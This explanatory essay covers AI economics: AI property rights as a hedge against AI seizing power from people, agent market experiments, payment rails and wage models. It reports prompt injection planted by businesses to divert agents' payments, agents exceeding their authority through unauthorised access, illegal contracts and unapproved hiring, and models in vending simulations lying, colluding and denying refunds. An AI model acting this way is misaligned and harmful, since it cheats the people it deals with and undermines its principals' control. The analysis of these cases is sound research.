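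Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted would not reliably resolve the prisoner's dilemma between them and people. The right gives the systems a share that people would otherwise keep, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later. It also works only for some payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's version, the systems need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to rebellion, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the systems to leaving them alone. A prize of 5,000 can cover both, but one of 3,999 can't, even though the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

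The two sides also could not sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to sue in. But courts could enforce small, ordinary contracts. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Without property rights, anyone could confiscate the computing time, and without the right to sue, people could threaten the system into a bad bargain. Companies already have these rights. In the example, each side gains 3 from each trade, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

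This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, short of the 5,000 needed. With a discount of 0.05%, the series adds up to 6,000 and passes 5,000 after about 3,600 trades. People and AI systems might make thousands of trades a day, in which case the discount on each would be negligible. The result depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with the prize.

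Even then, peace isn't guaranteed. Trading beats attacking if the other side trades, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The rights therefore make peace a second stable result alongside war. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. Each should then keep the peace as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If lasting trade is worth only 5,100, the limit is about 9%, so fairly little suspicion could start a war. Salib and Goldstein also argue that law gives both sides a shared expectation of how the other will behave, which may be the most valuable thing it could do here.

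Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. All these cases also involve humans, who could not replace the other side's workers with machines.

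Trade could also change the balance of power. Suppose an AI system's chance of winning a fight is 30% when it first gets the right to own property. With the numbers in the starting case, seizure is worth −5 to it, compared with 30 from trade. The system spends its earnings on chips and robots, and ten years later its chance of winning is 60%. Seizure is now the better option, even though both sides have become richer. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein think that rights which benefit both sides avoid this problem, but an exchange can leave both parties better off and still make one much stronger than the other.

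It is also unclear who would build such systems. In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib discusses whether companies could profitably make AI systems with rights. A company that had spent $1 billion on training would want a share of the system's earnings, and could perhaps get one by contract. But the larger the company's share, the less the system would gain from keeping the peace.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the proposal doesn't cover systems that could reliably overpower humanity, and that it fails if people run out of things to sell. AI systems might buy land and minerals from people for a while, but once they had bought what they wanted, peace would depend on the value of human work. If energy were the AI systems' main constraint, they would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The proposal therefore best suits a period when AI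 systems are dangerous but not yet dominant. It could be worth trying for that period alone, but it would have to avoid strengthening the systems so much that the period ended sooner.

### Whose decision it is

All of these arguments concern systems with aims of their own. In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in several incidents, but this is weak evidence about economic motives. The agents were generally working on tasks people had set them, and they had no money of their own, so the incidents don't show whether they would have paid for what they took if they could. The incidents are better evidence that an agent can exceed its instructions in pursuit of an assigned goal.

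An AI system whose aims matched its principal's would let the principal choose between trading and taking, unless its developer had built in a refusal to break the law. Salib and Goldstein note that if two groups with conflicting interests each had an AI that served them perfectly, the AI systems would be in conflict too. The model of seizure would then apply to the groups themselves. A government with an obedient army of robots would be more likely to win than one that had to persuade soldiers to fight, and it would depend less on the people it robbed.

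## How AI agents behave in markets today

People already let AI agents spend money, and researchers have built experimental markets to study how the agents behave. In these experiments, agents have ordered meals, hired one another, run shops and haggled over second-hand bicycles. The results are useful to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with a budget.

### Shopping and hiring in simulated markets

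*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of restaurants and contractors in which one agent shopped for each customer and another represented each business. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. If a customer wanted flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music, for example, the customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask about anything the listings left out, compare offers and pay.

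The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. An order was worth twice its average price if it met every requirement and nothing if it missed any. If the average price is $20, an agent that pays $18 for an order that meets every requirement gains its customer $22. If the customer required live music and the agent pays $15 at a restaurant without it, the customer loses $15.

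GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the search tool returned the three best matches. The stronger models did worse when the agents had to write their own searches, but they still beat a rule of buying the cheapest meal with the right dishes and ignoring everything else.

Longer lists of search results made the agents worse shoppers. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also tended to take the first offer that arrived, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for quick sellers, although in their mildest case it was 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer does customers no harm when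 all the offers are equally good, but when they differ, this habit would favor restaurants that answer quickly over those that cook better or charge less.

Some businesses invented awards and reviews, falsely warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants, or planted fake instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of this. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These models are all at least a year old, so the exact rates are out of date, but the models differed greatly on the same task.

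Agents can also hire each other. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) ran a market of 25 agents, five on each of five low-cost models, with different skills such as coding or document work. Each agent received tasks from an imaginary client, invited bids, picked a worker, judged the result and decided what to pay. On a bid of $10, the worker was guaranteed $5, and the hirer could withhold any part of the rest. Every six rounds, the program removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

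The market produced better work than agents doing their own tasks, and 1.58 times as much value per completed task after computing costs. But the hirers judged middling work poorly, and they underpaid for 14% of objectively adequate work. Agents that paid a larger share of what they had agreed to pay tended to end up richer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market pushes bad payers aside, though rich agents may have found it easier to pay in full.

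*Diagon* also measures the cost of trading. Bidding, choosing and judging all use computing time, and for a single task they cost more than the trade gained. These are the transaction costs that Coase wrote about, and they evidently remain when both sides are software. Because of these costs, contracts in the main experiment covered ten units of similar work. The experiment can't show that agents would choose a market, because the rules of the market version barred them from doing their own tasks.

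When the researchers let the agents see which model they were dealing with, trade between different models fell sharply, and neither the work nor the agents' wealth improved. If commercial agents behaved the same way, a market could split by who built the software, and a hirer might miss the best worker for the job.

### Exchange without instructions to trade

In both of those markets, the designers set the roles of buyer and seller. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) let agents exchange things but gave them no such roles and no advice on strategy. They ran 24 small worlds for up to 25 days, each with six identical agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost three a day plus a small amount each time it used the model, and shut down permanently at zero. An idle agent would last less than 13 days. Agents could create more energy only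 by solving cybersecurity puzzles, three of which were offered each day. They could also send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader.

In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They made 86 transfers, some of them loans, totaling about a seventh of their earnings. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that could not pay the next day's charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. In two of the worlds, no agent made a transfer.

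In half of these worlds, the elected leader decided who could work on the puzzles, while in the other half the program assigned puzzles at random. Giving leaders this power made the agents more unequal but reduced the number of working days on which no puzzles were assigned. Candidates offered access to puzzles in exchange for votes. One promised a supporter a slot, won the election, gave the slots to three others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

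The agents shared energy mainly when it kept another agent running. In four worlds where running out had no consequences, they still bargained over access to puzzles but made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where running out had consequences. In a separate world without puzzles, they talked and voted but transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang infer that exchange needed productive work. That may be right, but the inference rests on one world, where six agents held the same resource and couldn't make anything, so they had little to gain by trading.

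Most of this looks more like mutual aid and politics than a market with prices. The models had learned from human writing, in which people lend money, trade favours and apologise for broken promises. Nobody told them to do these things here, but people had built a world with scarcity, elections and a tool for transfers, where such habits were useful. The experiment shows that present models easily adopt familiar human arrangements, but not whether a superintelligence, or a system that had never read about people, would do the same. Every other experiment on agents as traders has the same limitation.

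### Trading real goods

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which called it the owner of a vending machine and told it to generate profits. It was an owner in name only, because it ran the shop while people set the goal and kept the money.

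Claude ran a shop badly in the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic wrote in its review that it would not hire Claude to run such a business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. It ran on newer models, which could see what each item had cost and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop had few losing weeks and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic changed so much at once that it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from more capable models, though the company gives much of the credit to checklists.

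It gives less credit to the AI chief executive it appointed to supervise the shopkeeper. The executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Cheap copies of a good manager might let a firm grow very large, but they would be poor auditors of each other because they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

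In the second phase, the agents also proposed contracts that were illegal or beyond their authority. When an engineer asked to fix the price of a large onion order for January, both agents readily proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague then told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a member of staff as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. People still approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble.

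In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents did all the bargaining. Sixty-nine employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language for a week without checking back with them. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the actual goods. Afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at an AI company, so a market of strangers would probably be less friendly.

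Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

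People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models almost equally fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance alone would often produce. The losses were small, but they could add up. Someone whose agent does $2.50 worse on each of 200 purchases a year loses $500 without any single deal looking bad. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate increasingly often as users look for better terms, and compare this to high-frequency share trading. They worry that people with the best agents would pull further ahead.

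A user told one Claude agent to buy itself something for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office. The purchase resembles final consumption by an AI, the last of the six roles described at the start. It shows that Claude can act as a consumer on request, but gives hardly any evidence that Claude wants things.

### Competition between AI-run firms

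Tests by employees in a friendly office shop give limited evidence about competition. Andon Labs also runs a simulation, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as a test of whether an agent can stay coherent and profitable over a very long task. The agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, paying daily fees and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. The main score is an average over five runs.

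In a multi-agent version, several models compete and can email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street, using pseudonyms in their messages. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure may not be comparable with scores from the solo version, which has no competing models.

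A seller that breaks a price agreement can make much more money at first. Suppose three machines each sell 100 cans a day at $3, and a can costs $1. Each makes $200 a day. If one of them cuts its price to $2.90 and takes all 300 customers, it makes $570 a day until the others respond. Customers benefit from the lower price, but they can't rely on sellers to break these agreements. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, reviewed by Aldridge, much simpler pricing programs learned to keep prices high by punishing any price cut, without communicating. In a 2025 study of language models, also reviewed by Aldridge, sellers colluded more when they could talk directly, and some models colluded more than others.

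In another reported case of cheating, a model gave its rivals the contact details of scammers. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds, but still lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but if he is right, dishonesty wasn't necessary to win. Models can also do badly by trusting too much. GPT-5.1, an older model, once paid a supplier before agreeing on what it was ordering, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

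These results are doubtful evidence that AI systems will cheat whenever no court can stop them. A commentary on *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation and had instructions to maximise profit, and that nobody enforced any rules. Honest people lie in poker, so deception in a simulation may not predict deception outside it. But the same commentary reports a concern at Andon Labs that models may not separate simulation from reality as reliably as a person playing a game does.

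Claude gave too much away in the office shop, while later versions of Claude cheated customers in the simulation. The versions, instructions and customers differed, so neither result should be expected to predict how an agent will treat people in another market. A company that wants an honest purchasing agent would have to test it with the same goal, powers and opportunities to cheat that it will have at work.

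### How agents pay and identify themselves

An agent that can bargain still needs a way to pay. The simplest way is to use its owner's card on an ordinary website, but websites and banks were built to treat automated buyers as suspicious, so several companies have proposed payment systems for agents.

One of them, x402, suits very small payments between programs. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched it in May 2025. It uses a long-neglected web code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Aldridge describes the steps. Ruth's agent asks a website for a traffic report, and the site replies with code 402 and its terms, say one cent. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth a dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. A third party checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and the site sends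 the report. The agent doesn't need an account with the site.

A payment doesn't establish who made it. ERC-8004, a draft standard proposed in August 2025, sets up three public registers on a blockchain. The first gives each agent an identity that links to a description of it, the second collects feedback from its clients, and the third records independent checks of its work. The registers would help Ruth avoid a supplier's agent with a record of late deliveries. But a dishonest owner could register many agents and have them praise each other, or build up a good record with one model and quietly switch to a cheaper one.

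The card networks and large platforms have stayed closer to existing payment systems. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in 2025 that give an agent a restricted substitute for the customer's card number. Google's payment protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations, uses what Bansal and colleagues call cryptographically signed "mandates". Ruth might sign one allowing her agent to buy four tyres for up to $600, so that the dealer and the bank can both check what she agreed to. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe tried to let customers complete the whole purchase in a chatbot, and from September 2025 some users could buy products without leaving ChatGPT.

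Real use has lagged far behind the announcements. In December 2025, Visa said that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, while its network handles more than 200 billion transactions a year. OpenAI retreated from its built-in checkout in March 2026 and left more of the process to merchants. x402 has had much larger numbers, but its traffic jumped in October 2025, when people were using it to buy a speculative token called PING. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk, citing the analytics firm Artemis, reported that x402 was carrying only about $28,000 a day, much of it from tests and artificial activity. Even if all of it had been genuine, that would be about $10 million a year. These figures are several months old, and use could have grown quickly since.

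Transaction counts are particularly easy to inflate, because one person can own both the wallet that pays and the wallet that receives. If a program passes the same $100 back and forth 1,000 times, the ledger records 1,000 payments totaling $100,000, even though nobody has bought anything. A better measure would be how many buyers with no connection to the seller repeatedly pay for something they use.

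### Who is legally the buyer or seller

For now, when an AI agent buys or sells something, the legal trader is always the person or organisation it acts for. The agent is not a person in law, so it can't own goods or owe money. If Ruth's agent buys tyres, the dealer can sue only Ruth or her company for payment. Proposals to let AI systems own property would change this.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A federal law of 2000 also recognises such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Anthropic wrote after its trading experiment that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong on the basic question of whether such deals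 are binding.

Businesses can't easily avoid responsibility for their software either. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to compensate him.

The law is much less settled when an agent makes a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led two parties' programs to trade with each other at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited an error, the judges asked what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the trading program. That approach is workable for a program with fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to a language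 model whose developers never thought about the goods it was trading.

Suppose Ruth's agent buys 40 tyres for $6,000 instead of four for $600. If a human employee had placed the order, a court would ask whether the dealer could reasonably believe that the employee had authority to do so. A court might well ask the same about an agent, and a signed mandate with a $600 limit would then be strong evidence for Ruth. If the dealer wins, Ruth may try to recover the money from the agent's developer, whose terms of service probably limit what it owes her. She could not discipline the agent or make it contribute to the loss, as she could with an employee, because it has no job or money to lose.

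A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent shop on a site. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent was shopping on Amazon through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, but an appeals court put the order on hold. If Amazon wins, large shops could decide which agents may use their sites, and customers might have to use a shop's own agent to buy from it.

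### Designed and undesigned agent economies

Such decisions will affect how closely agents' markets are tied to everybody else's. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by their permeability to the human economy and by whether somebody designed them or they simply grew as people adopted the technology. The two can combine in any way:

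| | Little exchange with the human economy | Free exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | The simulated restaurants of *Magentic Marketplace* | *Project Deal*, where agents traded real bicycles |
| Undesigned | Agents swapping favours in a credit that no shop accepts | Ruth's agent buying diesel with her card |

Most of the experiments belong in the first row, but Tomašev and colleagues expect the real agent economy to end up in the bottom right-hand corner, undesigned and with free exchange, unless people deliberately change course. This limits what the experiments can predict. A researcher can restart a simulated market after a price war, and the AI chief executive's mistakes led to only a few refunds. But in that economy, a fault in a popular purchasing agent could empty real warehouses before anyone noticed.

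One of their suggestions is to give agents their own currency and control how it converts into ordinary money. Suppose agents hold credits that people bought for $1 million, and owners can convert at most $10,000 worth a day. If a faulty program makes the credits nearly worthless overnight, agents rushing to spend them can't add $1 million of demand to the market for diesel or computing time the next morning. The people who bought the credits have still lost most of their money. The conversion limit protects everyone else, but that protection weakens as a larger share of ordinary business is done in credits.

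Tomašev and colleagues also think agent markets could direct effort towards public goals, an arrangement they call "mission economies". For example, a government could give research agents credits to spend on laboratory time for work on a neglected disease. The government would still have to decide what counts as progress and check the results. Checking could be difficult, since the hirers in *Diagon* had trouble judging even routine work of middling quality.

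No single user or company can choose how permeable the economy is. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as the result of many people's decisions, which makes it hard to change unless those people agree. Ruth could insist on approving every purchase herself, but if her competitors let their agents buy diesel within seconds of a price drop, she will pay more for fuel than they do. She will then probably give up the approvals, even if she would have preferred a market in which everyone kept them.

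## Wages and growth when AI can do all work

A business that lets an AI agent buy its diesel may still need drivers, a mechanic and someone to answer the phone. Economists have also modelled what would happen to wages if AI could do those jobs and every other one. In some models wages rise for a long time and in others they collapse, mostly because the models differ on what would still be scarce once AI workers were plentiful.

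### A thousandfold increase in labour

The simplest case comes from the researcher Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts from the Cobb–Douglas production function, which economists have used for about a century to relate a country's output to its inputs:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

*Y* is total output, *K* is capital (buildings, vehicles, machines and tools), and *L* is the amount of labour. *A* is technology, or how much the economy gets out of given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent α is between 0 and 1. In a competitive economy it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and economists often set it at about one-third for rich countries.

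Employers who compete for workers pay each of them about what one more worker would add to output. In this economy that makes the wage

w = (1−α)·A·(K/L)^α

So the wage depends on technology and on capital per worker. For example, an eleventh driver adds very little to a company with ten vans.

Suppose that AI systems able to do any job increase the economy's labour a thousandfold, while capital and technology stay the same. Capital per worker falls to a thousandth of what it was. With α at one-third, the wage falls to the cube root of a thousandth, which is a tenth, so a job that paid $30 an hour now pays $3. Total output meanwhile rises a hundredfold. Technology would have to improve tenfold to bring the wage back to $30, and at 1% a year that would take about 230 years. More capital would also help:

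| Labour | Capital | Technology | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | unchanged | unchanged | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 8 times | unchanged | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 125 times | unchanged | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 125 times | 2 times | 100% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | unchanged | 100% |

Investors would have a strong reason to supply that capital, because if it stayed fixed, the return on it would rise a hundredfold. A machine that used to earn 5% of its cost each year would earn 500%. Barnett worries that investors could not build new capital fast enough. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. AI could speed up construction and research, though, and he thinks wages might hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

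A thousandfold increase is also far beyond what the chips now on order could support. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the strongest models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a full-time worker, so 171 million agents would equal roughly 700 million people, a fifth of the world's workforce. If they could do any job, which today's agents can't, and capital stayed fixed, wages would fall by about 6%. The number of agents could rise quickly, because by Epoch AI's measure the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

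### Land and the limits of invention

Extra capital fully restores the wage only if people can make more of everything that production needs, and nobody can make much more land. Barnett therefore adds land to the equation. If land has an exponent of 0.1, the wage falls to half its original level when labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, and to a quarter when they both grow a millionfold.

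Better technology could make up the difference, as it has for the past two centuries. Before the Industrial Revolution, technology improved too slowly, so as populations grew, each extra farmer had less land to work and wages fell back to subsistence. Barnett expects something similar to happen again eventually, because invention must run into physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

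In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the scarcity of survivors pushes wages back up. AI workers would remove that limit, and wages could keep falling to the cost of running one more AI. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

The algebra supports the predicted direction of wages much better than the predicted dates. The production function doesn't determine when invention will slow down, which could take a very long time. A wage crash within 20 years would probably have to come from a shortage of factories and roads, and Barnett himself thinks rapid invention might offset that shortage. The argument also assumes that AI systems will multiply until an additional one earns barely enough to pay for its electricity, but their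 owners or a government might stop adding them well before then.

Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have other sources of income. Their company stands to profit from automation. The production function also does not specify who would receive that other income.

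### AI as labour or as capital

One could object that AI is a machine and therefore belongs in *K*. If the thousandfold increase goes there instead, capital per worker rises a thousandfold and the wage rises tenfold, from $30 an hour to $300. The predicted wage therefore rises or falls tenfold depending on whether an economist counts AI as capital or labor.

Most machines in the past have acted like *K* in the equation, capital that raises wages because machines and workers make each other more productive. Power looms replaced hand weavers, but they needed operators, who each produced far more cloth than a hand weaver had. Automatic telephone exchanges did not need operators, but the women who had worked the switchboards could look for other jobs. If the exchanges had been able to do those jobs as well, they would have competed with the women everywhere, as additional workers would. In a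 talk reproduced in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that no economic law makes technology create jobs. It has done so in the past because the supply of workers limited production.

AI that needs people to direct it works like capital, while AGI, which by definition doesn't need direction, works like labour. Today's AI is somewhere in between, depending on the job. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models this by dividing workers into those whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and clerks, those who build AI, and everyone else, such as nurses and managers. In the model, as AI becomes more productive, replaceable workers earn less because their pay follows the falling price of AI. Nurses' and managers' pay rises in line with national income, and the pay of people who build AI rises faster than that. A monopoly seller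 of AI would charge more for it, which would slow all these changes.

This is a plausible account of the next few years. But once AI could also nurse patients and design its own successors, it could replace everyone, and no one would be left in the model's two luckier groups.

### Restrepo's economy of compute

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* describes where an economy would end up if AI could do any work given enough compute, and the supply of compute kept growing without limit.

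Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or that work becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it and without its price soaring. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

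Suppose AI does everything except deliver parcels. If compute quadruples, factories make four times as many goods, but the number of deliveries stays the same. Goods pile up in warehouses, and the price of a delivery rises until it is worth diverting compute from the factories to drive the vans. The same thing happens with every other bottleneck, so AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. It may never take over some supplementary work, because the price of that work never rises enough to justify the compute.

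When every job is a bottleneck, output ends up as

Y = A·(Q + H)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and *A* now means the output from one unit of compute. In the Cobb–Douglas equation, capital and labour multiply each other, so an economy without workers produces nothing. Here people and compute simply add up. A person whose work would take three units of compute to replicate adds 3*A* to output and earns 3*A*. Workers left with supplementary tasks earn somewhat less than the compute that could replace them would cost.

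Suppose human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 million a year. If the economy also has 100 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%. In both cases they earn a total of $100 million a year. As compute grows, labour's share of income tends to zero, though nobody's pay has to fall.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that 10^54 operations a second might eventually be possible, which would make the combined capacity of ten billion brains negligible by comparison.

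He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as they used to, they would produce enough to pay themselves their old wages. If this were more than they earned in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output, but no such move can increase output in a competitive economy. So they must already earn at least their old wages in the AI economy.

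The proof requires compute and labour to be the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone needed farmland, they would have to outbid data centres for it, and workers could end up worse off than before. Barnett raises this problem, and it is the main reason Barnett and Restrepo disagree. Restrepo replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Wages could still fall, though, which would hurt workers who don't own land or other scarce resources.

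Individual workers can lose even when total wages rise. If compute is scarce during the transition, employers automate a task only when it becomes worthwhile, and pay adjusts gradually. If compute is plentiful and AI software is what limits automation, a surgeon's pay might keep rising while surgery is one of the last skills AI can't replicate, then drop sharply as soon as AI can replicate it.

In Restrepo's model, if AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute because some of the compute goes into making the rest more productive. If compute grows at 20% a year and the parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find is 2, the economy grows at 30% a year. Growth stays at that rate, instead of accelerating without limit, only because he takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't let a richer economy build chips ever faster.

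### A smaller share of a larger income

The average wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60% to 30% while output per worker rises from $100,000 to $300,000, the average wage goes up from $60,000 to $90,000.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. In official statistics, labour's share of American output fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output by more than it reduced workers' share. They estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in the United States and the 11 other countries they studied.

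Autor and Kausik's estimate is fragile, though, because the conclusion depends on the unit they use for capital, which should have no bearing on how automation affects pay. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which is about 5 if they measure capital in dollars but negative if they measure it in thousands of dollars. With their other estimates unchanged, switching to thousands would reverse the conclusion. They also caution that if labour's share of income falls because companies have more market power, wages should fall too.

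In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income only if employers can switch fairly easily between AI and workers, and even then the wage can rise. Labour's share matters a great deal for politics and for who owns what, but whether pay falls also depends on output.

### Costly physical work

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income tends to zero because compute can eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. But many things people do easily, such as walking over rough ground or picking up an egg, take a computer far more calculation than arithmetic does. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's model by separating mental from physical work.

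Suppose output depends equally on physical work, which only people can do, and on work that AI can do. Workers then keep half of all income permanently, and their wages rise as the economy grows. Growth is slower than if AI could do all work, because the physical work limits it. If compute grows at 20% a year and nothing else improves, output grows at 10%.

Labour's share stays positive only if physical work can't be automated with any amount of compute, or if compute stops growing before there is enough to automate it. If compute keeps growing, a very large compute requirement only delays the fall to zero. In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years, and labour's share falls from 100% to 50%. It takes over the physical work after about 92 years, and the share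 falls to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, AI would take over the physical work after 27 years.

Neither condition is a strong reason to expect labour's share to stay above zero in the long run. If no machine could do some kinds of work at any price, AGI would not have arrived, because AGI can by definition operate robots. A permanent limit on compute is more realistic, but labour's share would then stay above zero in Restrepo's original model too, and growth from adding compute would stop. Bara also says Restrepo assumes that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo already lets the costs differ. The extension is most useful for what it adds about timing, since an 80-year gap between the automation of office work and of plumbing would cover two working lives.

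### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as the economy moves toward full automation. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines take over steadily harder ones. In their model, output requires every task, so doing more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

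Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over the easy tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable. Later, too many workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, and wages fall. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 80% of all tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

New capital can prevent the drop, because more machines doing the automated tasks make human work scarce again. The result depends on which grows faster. With the numbers that Korinek and Suh choose, and some tasks always left for people, wages in the long run behave as follows:

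| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 14% | 8% a year |
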